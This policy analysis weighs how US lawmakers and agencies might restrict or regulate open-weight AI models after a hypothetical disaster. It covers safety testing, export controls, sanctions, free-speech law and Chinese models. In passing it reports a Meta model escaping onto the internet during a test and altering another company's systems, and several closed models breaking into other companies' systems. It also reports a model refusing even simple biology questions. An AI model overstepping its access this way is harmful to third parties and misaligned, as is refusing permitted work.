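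The denials do not cover the whole claim, which was also about the laboratories' allies. One official might also see a proposal to license dangerous models as a safety rule, while another sees it as a ban. But the claim comes from a single unnamed person, and Axios does not identify a laboratory, a meeting or a document, so it is weak evidence that closed developers would steer the response to a disaster.

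Stout argues that a ban on open-weight models would give a small group of American companies a legally protected advantage. Amodei accepts that stopping American businesses from using these models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim.

Some companies also have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people run them on, and Microsoft rents out the servers. Mowshowitz thinks such companies want models to be cheap so that customers spend more on everything else. By August 2, 235 companies had signed the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). This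 coalition would probably oppose a general ban proposed after a disaster, although some members might stay silent if people had died.

### The case for duties on every capable model

Lawmakers who wanted a broader response could build on existing state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they publish the weights. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law, with the same two thresholds but a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on January 1,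 2027.

These laws treat open and closed models alike, but they could fail to cover the model that attackers used. Amodei points out that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a distilled model might have dangerous abilities and still fall below the 10^26 threshold. Its developer might also earn far less than $500 million. After an attack with such a model, the obvious fix would be to lower the thresholds or replace them with tests of a model's abilities. Lawmakers could make that change for every developer, or only for those that publish weights.

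The FRONTIER Act would apply similar rules nationally. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, says its requirements include safety plans and reports on the risks of using models inside the company. A full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the government could also suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz cites an early analysis that concluded the bill would not end open release but would let a regulator move the thresholds.

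Amodei's July statement shows why the head of a closed laboratory might prefer a broad rule to a ban. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the model is open. His second worry is misuse by criminals or terrorists. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because their developers lose control of them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

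He proposes three measures instead: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He writes that whether open models are more dangerous "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

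Critics suspect that this proposal would lead indirectly to a ban. Masnick accuses Anthropic in a headline of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Alexander notes that Amodei praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, at a time when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. The suspicion is reasonable for frontier models, because some would probably fail a strict test if their developers wanted to publish them. But closed developers, including Anthropic, would have a new duty to submit their own models to the same compulsory tests, so the proposal is not aimed mainly at open release.

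Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also said in an interview that companies should have to "test their models for malicious use applications", which he estimated would take about a week (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). He wanted to keep extreme hacking and virology skills away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", partly by tracking AI chips, but he did not mention open-weight models.

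His other work on open-weight models does not amount to a call for a ban either. He co-wrote a 2025 paper that describes the models' "unique advantages and risks" and lists 16 technical problems in managing them, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, the research group FAR.AI's page on his publications. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter was more critical in 2026, stressing how little control developers have after release. If lawmakers combined Hendrycks's two demands, however, they might well stop developers from publishing a model that failed its tests.

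In the interview, he said he published his AI strategy early so that there would be "at least something lying around" when AI became more prominent and people asked what to do. His reasoning resembles Kingdon's.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require foreign models to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. China already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public, though mainly to check their political content. The article mentions two proposals for how to organise the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors.

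MacCarthy's best argument for treating open and closed models equally compares two Meta models. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy finds it absurd that publication should exempt the newer model from tests that the older one would face. The White House's August framework for voluntary reviews appears to include that exemption.

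The main difficulty is that a foreign developer could ignore the tests and publish its weights on a website outside the United States. Attackers could still download the model there, even though American hosts would have to refuse it. MacCarthy's answer is to cooperate with China on a few shared dangers. Amodei also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks the Chinese government might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. Such cooperation would be hard to arrange in the weeks after an attack, particularly if the model were Chinese.

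Rules that apply equally to all developers can also predictably disadvantage some of them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends public testing, then common standards for open and closed models, and finally restrictions based on the results. The author, who has studied Chinese AI for a Washington think tank, expects that no existing Chinese model would come close to passing. The standards would begin as voluntary guidelines, because the agency that writes them cannot make them binding, and the author estimates that a strong testing programme would cost $60 million a year. Such a programme could make a later ban easier to defend in court and to allies. It could also turn a standard for all developers into a restriction aimed at the use of one country's models.

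### The case for restricting neither

The July letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also warns that a few closed systems would be single points of failure, and that outsiders might not notice when one went wrong. With open weights, many people can look for problems and fix them. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July breach gave the signatories a timely example.

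But the letter would be less persuasive after a disaster. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". After a lethal attack with an open-weight model, opponents could cite the attack as such a harm. The signatories would then have to show that the benefits to defenders outweighed a loss that everyone had seen.

Uren offers supporters of open release a stronger argument. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren concluded that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He considered keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and favored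 improving security in government and business instead. A disaster would not refute this argument, and might strengthen it if the attackers had used a flaw that the victim could have fixed.

Uren was pessimistic about the politics, though. A month later, he expected both the American and Chinese governments to rein in open release. Improving security across an economy takes years and gives a president few immediate measures to sign after an attack.

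Stout also argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a closed model cannot protect billions of devices, but a small open model on each device could check emails for fraud and review system logs. He would put more responsibility on companies that provide access to models, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. This would increase the pressure on closed developers and hosts, but not on publishers of weights. It would have little effect on an attacker with a private copy, the case that would most worry legislators after a disaster.

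Sacks objects that safety rules would entrench the leading closed companies. Mowshowitz replies that the proposals he has seen would place most of their burden on those companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, leaves out nearly all open-weight models. He recognises that supporters of openness fear a later amendment would extend the Act to those models, but he dismisses the fear because a government determined to stop open release already has other tools. The fear seems more reasonable in the case of an attack with a model the Act did not cover, since its sponsors would then have a reason to extend it.

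### Would attackers gain more than defenders?

Much of the disagreement is about whether wide access to a model helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. He cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that AI might speed up vaccine design, but many people could die before they received the vaccine.

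The argument is weaker for hacking, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of learning about it. But Hendrycks believes attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Old industrial equipment is hard to update, and an operator may not be able to switch it off for repairs.

Alexander is less worried about biology. He notes that the median death toll of the bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so a small attack would alarm governments before a large one happened. He admits that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small attack might never come. If the first AI-assisted attack were very large, a policy of waiting for evidence would have failed to prevent it.

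Nobody has settled this question, and Amodei himself claims only that an advantage for attackers is at least as likely as the opposite. But biology also differs from hacking in how closed developers guard against misuse. They struggle to tell a criminal hacker from a legitimate one, whereas they block biology questions so broadly that Anthropic's Fable has refused even simple ones. An attacker who wanted help with a pathogen would therefore have more reason to choose an open-weight model. Investigators could then more easily argue that publishing the weights had made the attack possible, and lawmakers could point to closed models as proof that the danger was avoidable.

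### Which conditions favour which response?

The scale of the harm would mainly affect whether lawmakers passed anything, and the South Korean thefts were probably too small to make them act. At some level of danger, the security agencies would probably insist on limits whatever the industry wanted. The policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted by Mowshowitz, sees "no world" in which the agencies let every private individual pose a threat on the scale of a nation state.

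The kind of harm would do more to determine whether lawmakers restrict open release or regulate all developers. A biological attack would make the strongest case for restricting open release, because closed models are better guarded against assisting one and defenders cannot repair a human body as they repair software. After a cyberattack, a law on open-weight models alone would be harder to justify. Closed models have also helped criminals, and by August 2026 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all broken into other companies' systems. If attackers combined open and closed models, the case for rules covering all developers would be stronger.

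Democratic control of Congress favors a broader law, but President Trump's veto is a major obstacle. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill would need Trump's support or that of many Republicans. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have sponsors from each party. So does a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. That bill might attract votes after an attack with a Chinese model, even if distillation had played no part in the attack. The administration could act first and more narrowly without Congress, as it did against Anthropic in June.

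The bills already proposed also make duties on all developers more likely. The Center for AI Safety's list of new federal proposals in July included the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill and the distillation bill, but none that would require a licence only for publishing weights. Someone could write one quickly, but it would start without the sponsors and negotiations that the FRONTIER Act already has.

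Amending the FRONTIER Act would be easier. Its power to suspend a dangerous model would not stop people from using weights they had already downloaded, and lawmakers would notice this after a disaster. They could then require developers to prove, before release, that they could carry out a suspension order, which would in effect prohibit open release.

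## Can the law stop weights from being published, exported or used?

An administration that wanted to act after a disaster would have to use its existing powers until Congress passed a new law. Most of those powers apply when someone sells or sends something to an identifiable person, so they are hard to apply to a file that anyone can download for free. As of early December 2026, no American export rule lists model weights as a controlled item, and the rules generally exclude anything a developer has already published.

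### Why published weights fall outside export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for products with both civilian and military uses. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that BIS can control a product by listing it under a classification number or by restricting particular buyers and uses. These restrictions work even for American products that are not on the list.

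Section 734.7 of the rules excludes published software and technology. If BIS listed a model's weights, a developer would need a licence to send them privately to a partner in Singapore, but one that posted them on a public website could argue that they were now published and no longer covered. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion reflects the value placed on access to information by the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

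If export rules did not exclude published material, BIS would have a stronger legal argument against open-weight models than it had against closed ones. Its argument was weak when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners away from two hosted models, and lawyers doubted that it was controlling an export. A user who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives an answer but not the model, and Lawfare called it "far from clear" that remote use counts as an export. Someone who downloads the weights does receive the model, and Harvard Law Review considers access to weights "probably a technology release".

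### The 2025 control that exempted open models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once included model weights in its export controls. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a classification for weights, 4E091. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the classification covered only models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It did not cover published weights, and the official BIS summary described the target as "certain advanced closed-weight" models.

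The threshold could also rise. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not control any model trained with fewer calculations than the most advanced published one. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. The exemption apparently did not depend on who had published the larger model, so a Chinese release could have loosened the control on an American company's private weights. Regulators presumably thought that guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download one of similar size.

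The control could also cover a company that trained a published model further and kept the result private, if the extra training exceeded a separate threshold. The National Law Review gives that threshold as 2.5 × 10^25 calculations or 25% of the calculations used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the example above, it would have been 7.5 × 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the rule would have covered almost none of the "uncensored" versions that people make of open-weight models.

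The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered weights produced abroad in facilities that use controlled American chips. Under the rule, cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train a listed model might be aiding an illegal export. They were supposed to ask such customers whether they planned to send the weights abroad.

Officials had practical and political reasons to exempt open models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points to the difficulty of containing weights once they are published. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* cites the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

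The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. But the Commerce Department only issued a press release telling its staff not to enforce the rule, which did not repeal it. A year later, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The department did not repeal most of it until November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The first American export control on weights was legally in effect for 22 months and did not cover any open-weight models.

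### What rule would reach publication itself?

To require a licence to publish weights, BIS would have to create a new classification for them and add an exception to Section 734.7 like the one in the 2020 rule on gun files.

BIS could make both changes quickly. It filed its November 2026 rule on the 16th, put it into force on the 19th and allowed 60 days for public comments afterwards. Writing a rule takes longer than issuing one. The department needed 18 months to formally repeal a rule that it had already stopped enforcing, though it was under no pressure to hurry. After a disaster, officials could probably adapt the text of 4E091, delete the exemption for published weights and replace the computing threshold with a test of a model's hacking or biological skill.

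The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 might slow new controls on weights a little. When BIS controls an emerging technology, the Act requires it to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same thing, how the control would affect American development, and whether the control would work. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by these standards, and thinks this explains why agencies have imposed so few. If Chinese developers offered weights of similar quality, opponents of a control could argue that the technology was already being developed abroad and that the control wouldn't work. But courts usually defer to the government on export decisions, so these arguments are more likely to influence officials than judges.

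A letter to a single company, like the one Anthropic received, would be faster than a rule and most useful while the weights were still private. The developer might reply that posting the files would count as publication and end the government's authority. According to Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic, which had published no weights, had a plausible argument under Section 734.7. An open-weight developer that received its letter after release would have a much stronger argument.

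Even a well-drafted export rule would leave gaps. Like the gun rule, it would not stop private transfers inside the country, and export controls on open models do little about domestic misuse, according to an article in Just Security. Thieves and intermediaries could also get around the controls, as they have with chips. According to the article, developers would also have to check the identity of everyone who received a model, which would defeat the purpose of open release.

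Congress could avoid some of these problems with a law that covers publication at home as well as abroad. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the Commerce Department's 2024 study of open weights, describes several restrictions milder than a ban. A developer might have to release a model in stages, or the government might license the organisations that receive the weights. NTIA also noted that none of these restrictions would remove the danger if other countries did not restrict similar models.

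### The Entity List and published models

American officials can do less about a foreign developer. They often turn to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list covers what people send to those organisations, such as chips, software or technical data. It is not a general ban on dealing with them, despite its reputation, and it does not cover an American company's download of a listed laboratory's published weights, because the company is receiving the product rather than sending it.

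Putting a developer on the Entity List can have little effect on downloads of its models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Hugging Face continued to distribute the company's models and used one itself after the July 2026 break-in.

The indirect effects can still be serious. A listed developer has more trouble getting American chips and software, which may delay its next model. An American host has to be careful about what it sends the developer, for example when the two work together to make a model run faster. Some companies may stop using the model because they fear stricter measures later or do not want to explain the choice to customers. These reactions are hard to predict because the law does not require them.

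A listed developer may have subsidiaries or partners that are not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but it later suspended the change, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. The extension made it harder to buy American products through a subsidiary, but it did not affect anyone's right to download published weights.

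### Supply-chain orders, sanctions and procurement bans

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers come closer to covering downloads. Under Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, the department can prohibit the purchase, installation or use of information technology that a foreign adversary could exploit. The order deals with imports, as Harvard Law Review notes, so it could be used against a Chinese model entering the United States but not an American model leaving it.

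The department used these powers in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It barred the company from selling or updating its products in the United States but did not penalise customers who kept using them. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had to switch anyway. An open-weight model keeps working without contact with its developer, so a similar order would have to cover its use as well as its supply, and the government would have to find out who was running it.

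Treasury Department sanctions would bar Americans from almost all business with a named developer. An American company could not pay the developer for server access or hire it to adapt a model. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Freely available weights are a harder case because sanctions and supply-chain orders both depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that exempts "informational materials". Congress added the exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, to protect the flow of books, films and similar works across borders.

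Courts do not appear to have decided whether model weights count as informational materials. A company that sued over the June 2026 order argued that Fable and its outputs do. In 2020, federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because of the exemption for such materials. That reasoning may not extend to weights, because TikTok carries videos that people watch and a weights file mainly makes a computer do something. The Treasury also applies the exemption only to works that already exist, which would help someone who downloaded a published model but not someone who ordered a new version from the sanctioned developer.

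A procurement ban involves fewer legal difficulties, since the government is deciding what it buys and runs. Congress can extend such a ban to contractors, as it did in a 2018 law on equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That law stops federal agencies from buying the equipment and from contracting with companies that use it. A similar ban on a model could affect a large part of the economy, because many companies sell to the government. It would not apply to a hospital or start-up without federal contracts unless other rules extended it to them.

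Congress could go further than any of these powers allow. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing any AI model from China or exporting American models there, and Just Security reports that the bill covered open-source models. Such a law could override the Berman Amendment, which is a statute, but not the First Amendment.

### Are model weights speech?

The closest court rulings concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Two academics challenged the rules. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post programs on his website for a course.

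In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the instructions a programmer writes, to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. But the ruling has little force as a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

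In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules, which had changed by then. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. A government lawyer defending a restriction on weights would rely on that point, since a model is dangerous because of what it can do.

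The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told NTIA that weights "communicate information to a computer" and that people who wish to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that source code and weights should be treated similarly. NTIA also cited an opposing article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

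The case for protecting weights as speech seems weaker than the case for source code. Central to both encryption rulings was that a programmer can read source code and learn how a method works, but nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Weights are more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is protected. But researchers analyse weights with special software to find out how a model works, and they publish the results. NTIA accepted that restrictions would make this research harder. A court might therefore give weights some protection without treating them exactly like a scientific paper.

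If weights are not speech, the government needs little more than a rational reason for a licensing rule. If they are, judges start from a strong presumption against requiring permission before publication. They would expect clear criteria, a short deadline for each decision and a quick way to challenge a refusal in court. Ordinary export licensing does badly on the last point because Congress has barred courts from reviewing most export decisions, so BIS could not expect its usual procedure to survive. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. These protections would slow the government somewhat but could keep courts from striking down the rule.

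Judges might also be more willing to allow a restriction after many people had died. In 1979 a federal judge decided the danger was great enough to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere and the order no longer served a purpose. An injunction against a popular open-weight model would have the same problem from the first day, because copies would already be available elsewhere.

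In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, relying mainly on the risk that China could obtain Americans' data. The same reasoning would apply to a ban on using a foreign chatbot that sends its users' questions to servers in China. It would be a weaker argument for banning a downloaded model, because a company can run one without sending anything to the developer. The government would need better evidence of another danger, such as hidden instructions in the model.

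### Where controls could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the danger from published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a supply or service that many people need and only a few companies provide. The chips that developers need to train the next model may be one, but the published file clearly is not.

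The administration's recent rules reflect a similar view. The same November 2026 rule that removed 4E091, ending even the formal control on finished weights, tightened controls on the computing power used to produce them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

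These controls affect developers much more than attackers. The November rule applies above a total processing performance (a measure of chip power) of 12 million, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An attacker can run even a large open-weight model on a single server with eight H100s, about 1% of the threshold. The rule might delay a Chinese laboratory's next model, but it would not stop a criminal group from renting enough computing power to run the current one.

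Chips may not remain a chokepoint, either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that they will, and that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to the servers that run models. Its criticism of relying on chips alone is persuasive, but limits on server access would restrict open-weight models much less than closed ones.

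One reasonable reply is MacCarthy's point that the government can reach hosting sites and cloud companies even if it cannot reach every copy. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims, also looks to such firms. A host can remove a model's page within minutes. A cloud company can search its own model catalogue, refuse new customers for the model and report suspicious use.

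Determined attackers could still find a copy elsewhere, and removal would be incomplete even on American sites. A host can automatically recognise exact copies of a file, but a derivative model has different weights, so this check would miss it. To find all the versions of a popular model, the host would have to test or compare thousands of uploads, and it would miss some versions and wrongly flag some unrelated models.

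The government would also need legal authority to order the removal. A supply-chain order might provide that authority for a Chinese model. For an American model, officials would need an export rule with an exception for published weights, or a new law. In the meantime, they could ask hosts to cooperate, and most large companies would probably agree after a deadly attack.

### An invented example

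In this fictional case, a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills on day 0. A criminal group downloads them on day 5 and removes the safeguards. On day 120, the group uses its private copy to shut down hospital computers in several American cities, and patients die. Investigators seize a server and identify the model within a week, which is optimistic. On day 130, the US government issues an order. The laboratory plans to publish its next model on day 200.

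| Instrument used on day 130 | The attacker | An American hosting site | An ordinary American company | The next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule that covers published weights | Keeps the private copy | Needs a licence to go on offering the files publicly | Can keep running the model, but may need a licence to send it to an office abroad | An American developer would need a licence to publish; the foreign laboratory can still publish abroad |
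| Entity List | Keeps the private copy | Can keep the files online, but needs a licence to send the laboratory controlled technology | Can keep running the model | The laboratory has more trouble getting American chips and software |
| Supply-chain order | Keeps the private copy and ignores the order | Has to remove the files if the order covers distribution | Has to stop running the model if the order covers use | The order can cover the laboratory's later models, but only inside the United States |
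| Sanctions | Keeps the private copy | Has to stop doing business with the laboratory; the free files may be exempt | Has to stop paying the laboratory, but may be able to keep its free copy | The laboratory loses American customers and suppliers, but can still publish abroad |
| Procurement ban | Keeps the private copy | Loses government customers for the model | Has to stop only if it is a contractor and the ban covers contractors | Government agencies cannot use it if the ban includes later versions |

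By day 130, the group has had the weights for 125 days. Even an order on day 121 would have left the group with its copy. To keep the weights from this group, the government would have needed to act before day 5, when nobody had yet been harmed and the model was one of many new releases.

The order would work better against copycats. Someone who hears about the attack on day 121 and looks for the model on day 135 may find that the usual page has gone. That delay could matter if hospitals use it to fix the flaw that the first group exploited. But thousands of people would also learn from news of the attack which model to look for, and many might download it in the ten days before the order. To limit copying, officials would do better to phone the main hosts on day 127, as soon as they knew the model's name, than to wait for the order.

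Ordinary companies bear much of the burden of a supply-chain order that covers use. A company that uses the model to check its own software for flaws would have to find and test a replacement, and its systems might be less well protected in the meantime. It would have to do this even though it has broken no law and its copy has harmed nobody. The order affects the company because it has a known address, employs lawyers and fears a fine.

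The developer's location matters most for the release planned on day 200. If the laboratory were American, an export rule in force on day 130 could stop it from publishing the new weights without a licence, though the laboratory could challenge the rule under the First Amendment. The government could enforce the rule because the laboratory's staff and property would be within its reach. The laboratory in the example is foreign, so it can upload the files to a server in its own country.

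A restriction on one laboratory could also soon become ineffective. By day 200, more than six months after the original release, other developers might well have published models as capable as the one behind the attack. An order naming only that model would then protect nobody, so the government would have to extend it to every model with similar capabilities. Even then, it would mainly bind lawful users and the developers of unpublished models.

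## How would it matter if the model were Chinese?

If a disaster were traced to a foreign laboratory's open-weight model, the laboratory would quite likely be Chinese, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. American officials could then restrict Chinese technology instead of open release. Since early 2025 they have responded to strong Chinese models mainly with measures against Chinese technology, and even the harshest critics of those models in Congress want more American open-weight models.

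### What governments banned after DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time and cost far less to use. Its chat app soon topped Apple's American download chart. Texas banned the app from state devices on January 31, Australia's federal government banned DeepSeek from its own devices on February 4, and New York State followed on February 10. Officials imposed these bans without any disaster to prompt them, mainly because they worried that DeepSeek stored users' questions on servers in China, where the authorities could demand them.

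Most of the bans covered only DeepSeek's app and website, so a company could still run R1 on its own server, which sends nothing to China. Australia's order also mentioned DeepSeek "products", which might include a downloaded copy. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for the general public in February over privacy problems, then allowed them again in April. The weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout, and by the end of January Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud servers. According to Just Security, no major provider except Microsoft has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, and Microsoft's documentation now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer.

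Senator Josh Hawley introduced his bill to ban imports of Chinese AI nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill never left committee, though the Atlantic Council, a think tank that opposes such bans, sees similarities to it in the proposals of 2026. Congress imposed a narrower restriction in the defence law of December 2025, ordering the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

A single impressive Chinese model was enough to prompt binding rules within two weeks. Governments imposed them on their own staff, which takes little legal authority and upsets few companies. After a disaster, officials could easily extend such rules to contractors, and perhaps later to hospitals and power companies.

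### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet. Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several general benchmarks, but British and American government testers found it well behind the leading closed models at hacking. The alarm in Washington was therefore at least as much about competition as about security. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes both motives for a possible ban: preventing a crippling cyber incident and keeping America's lead.

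The administration already had its four abandoned plans from 2025. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules within the government that summer for the plan that relied on supply-chain powers.

More ideas appeared in July 2026. Just Security lists a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and what it calls the "puzzling idea" of using export controls to limit what American companies import. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks debating options that included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business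 with Chinese developers of open models.

Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected. They feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were planning to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their lead. In calls and private messages, the executives argued that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended open models in his first post on X on July 24. The administration then backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

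At most, the retreat shows that industry can block a ban when nobody has been hurt. The president may instead have waited because he wanted a friendly summit with Xi Jinping, who was due to visit in September. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then.

Officials could also discourage Chinese models without a ban. One Axios source described a "slower and more durable" process using procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies. OpenAI's Dean Ball had predicted something similar, writing, "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" (quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). He warned against scaring the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then go to less reputable hosts.

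This kind of pressure would probably be the fastest response to a disaster. If a model had just caused a hospital to shut down, a bank's lawyers would not wait for a statute before removing the model. But the pressure would not be binding, so it would not count under the forecast's test, even if most large companies stopped using Chinese models within a month.

### Distillation as an accusation

The administration's main complaint about Moonshot was that it had copied American technology. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, had already accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, and the administration promised a crackdown (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Scott Bessent, the Treasury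 secretary, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct.

Kratsios objected to covert copying on an industrial scale, but he defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* points out that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models. On this view, Moonshot's offence was the way it trained K3, and a Chinese company that kept its weights private could have committed the same offence. It would also follow that an American company could publish the weights of an honestly trained model without facing penalties.

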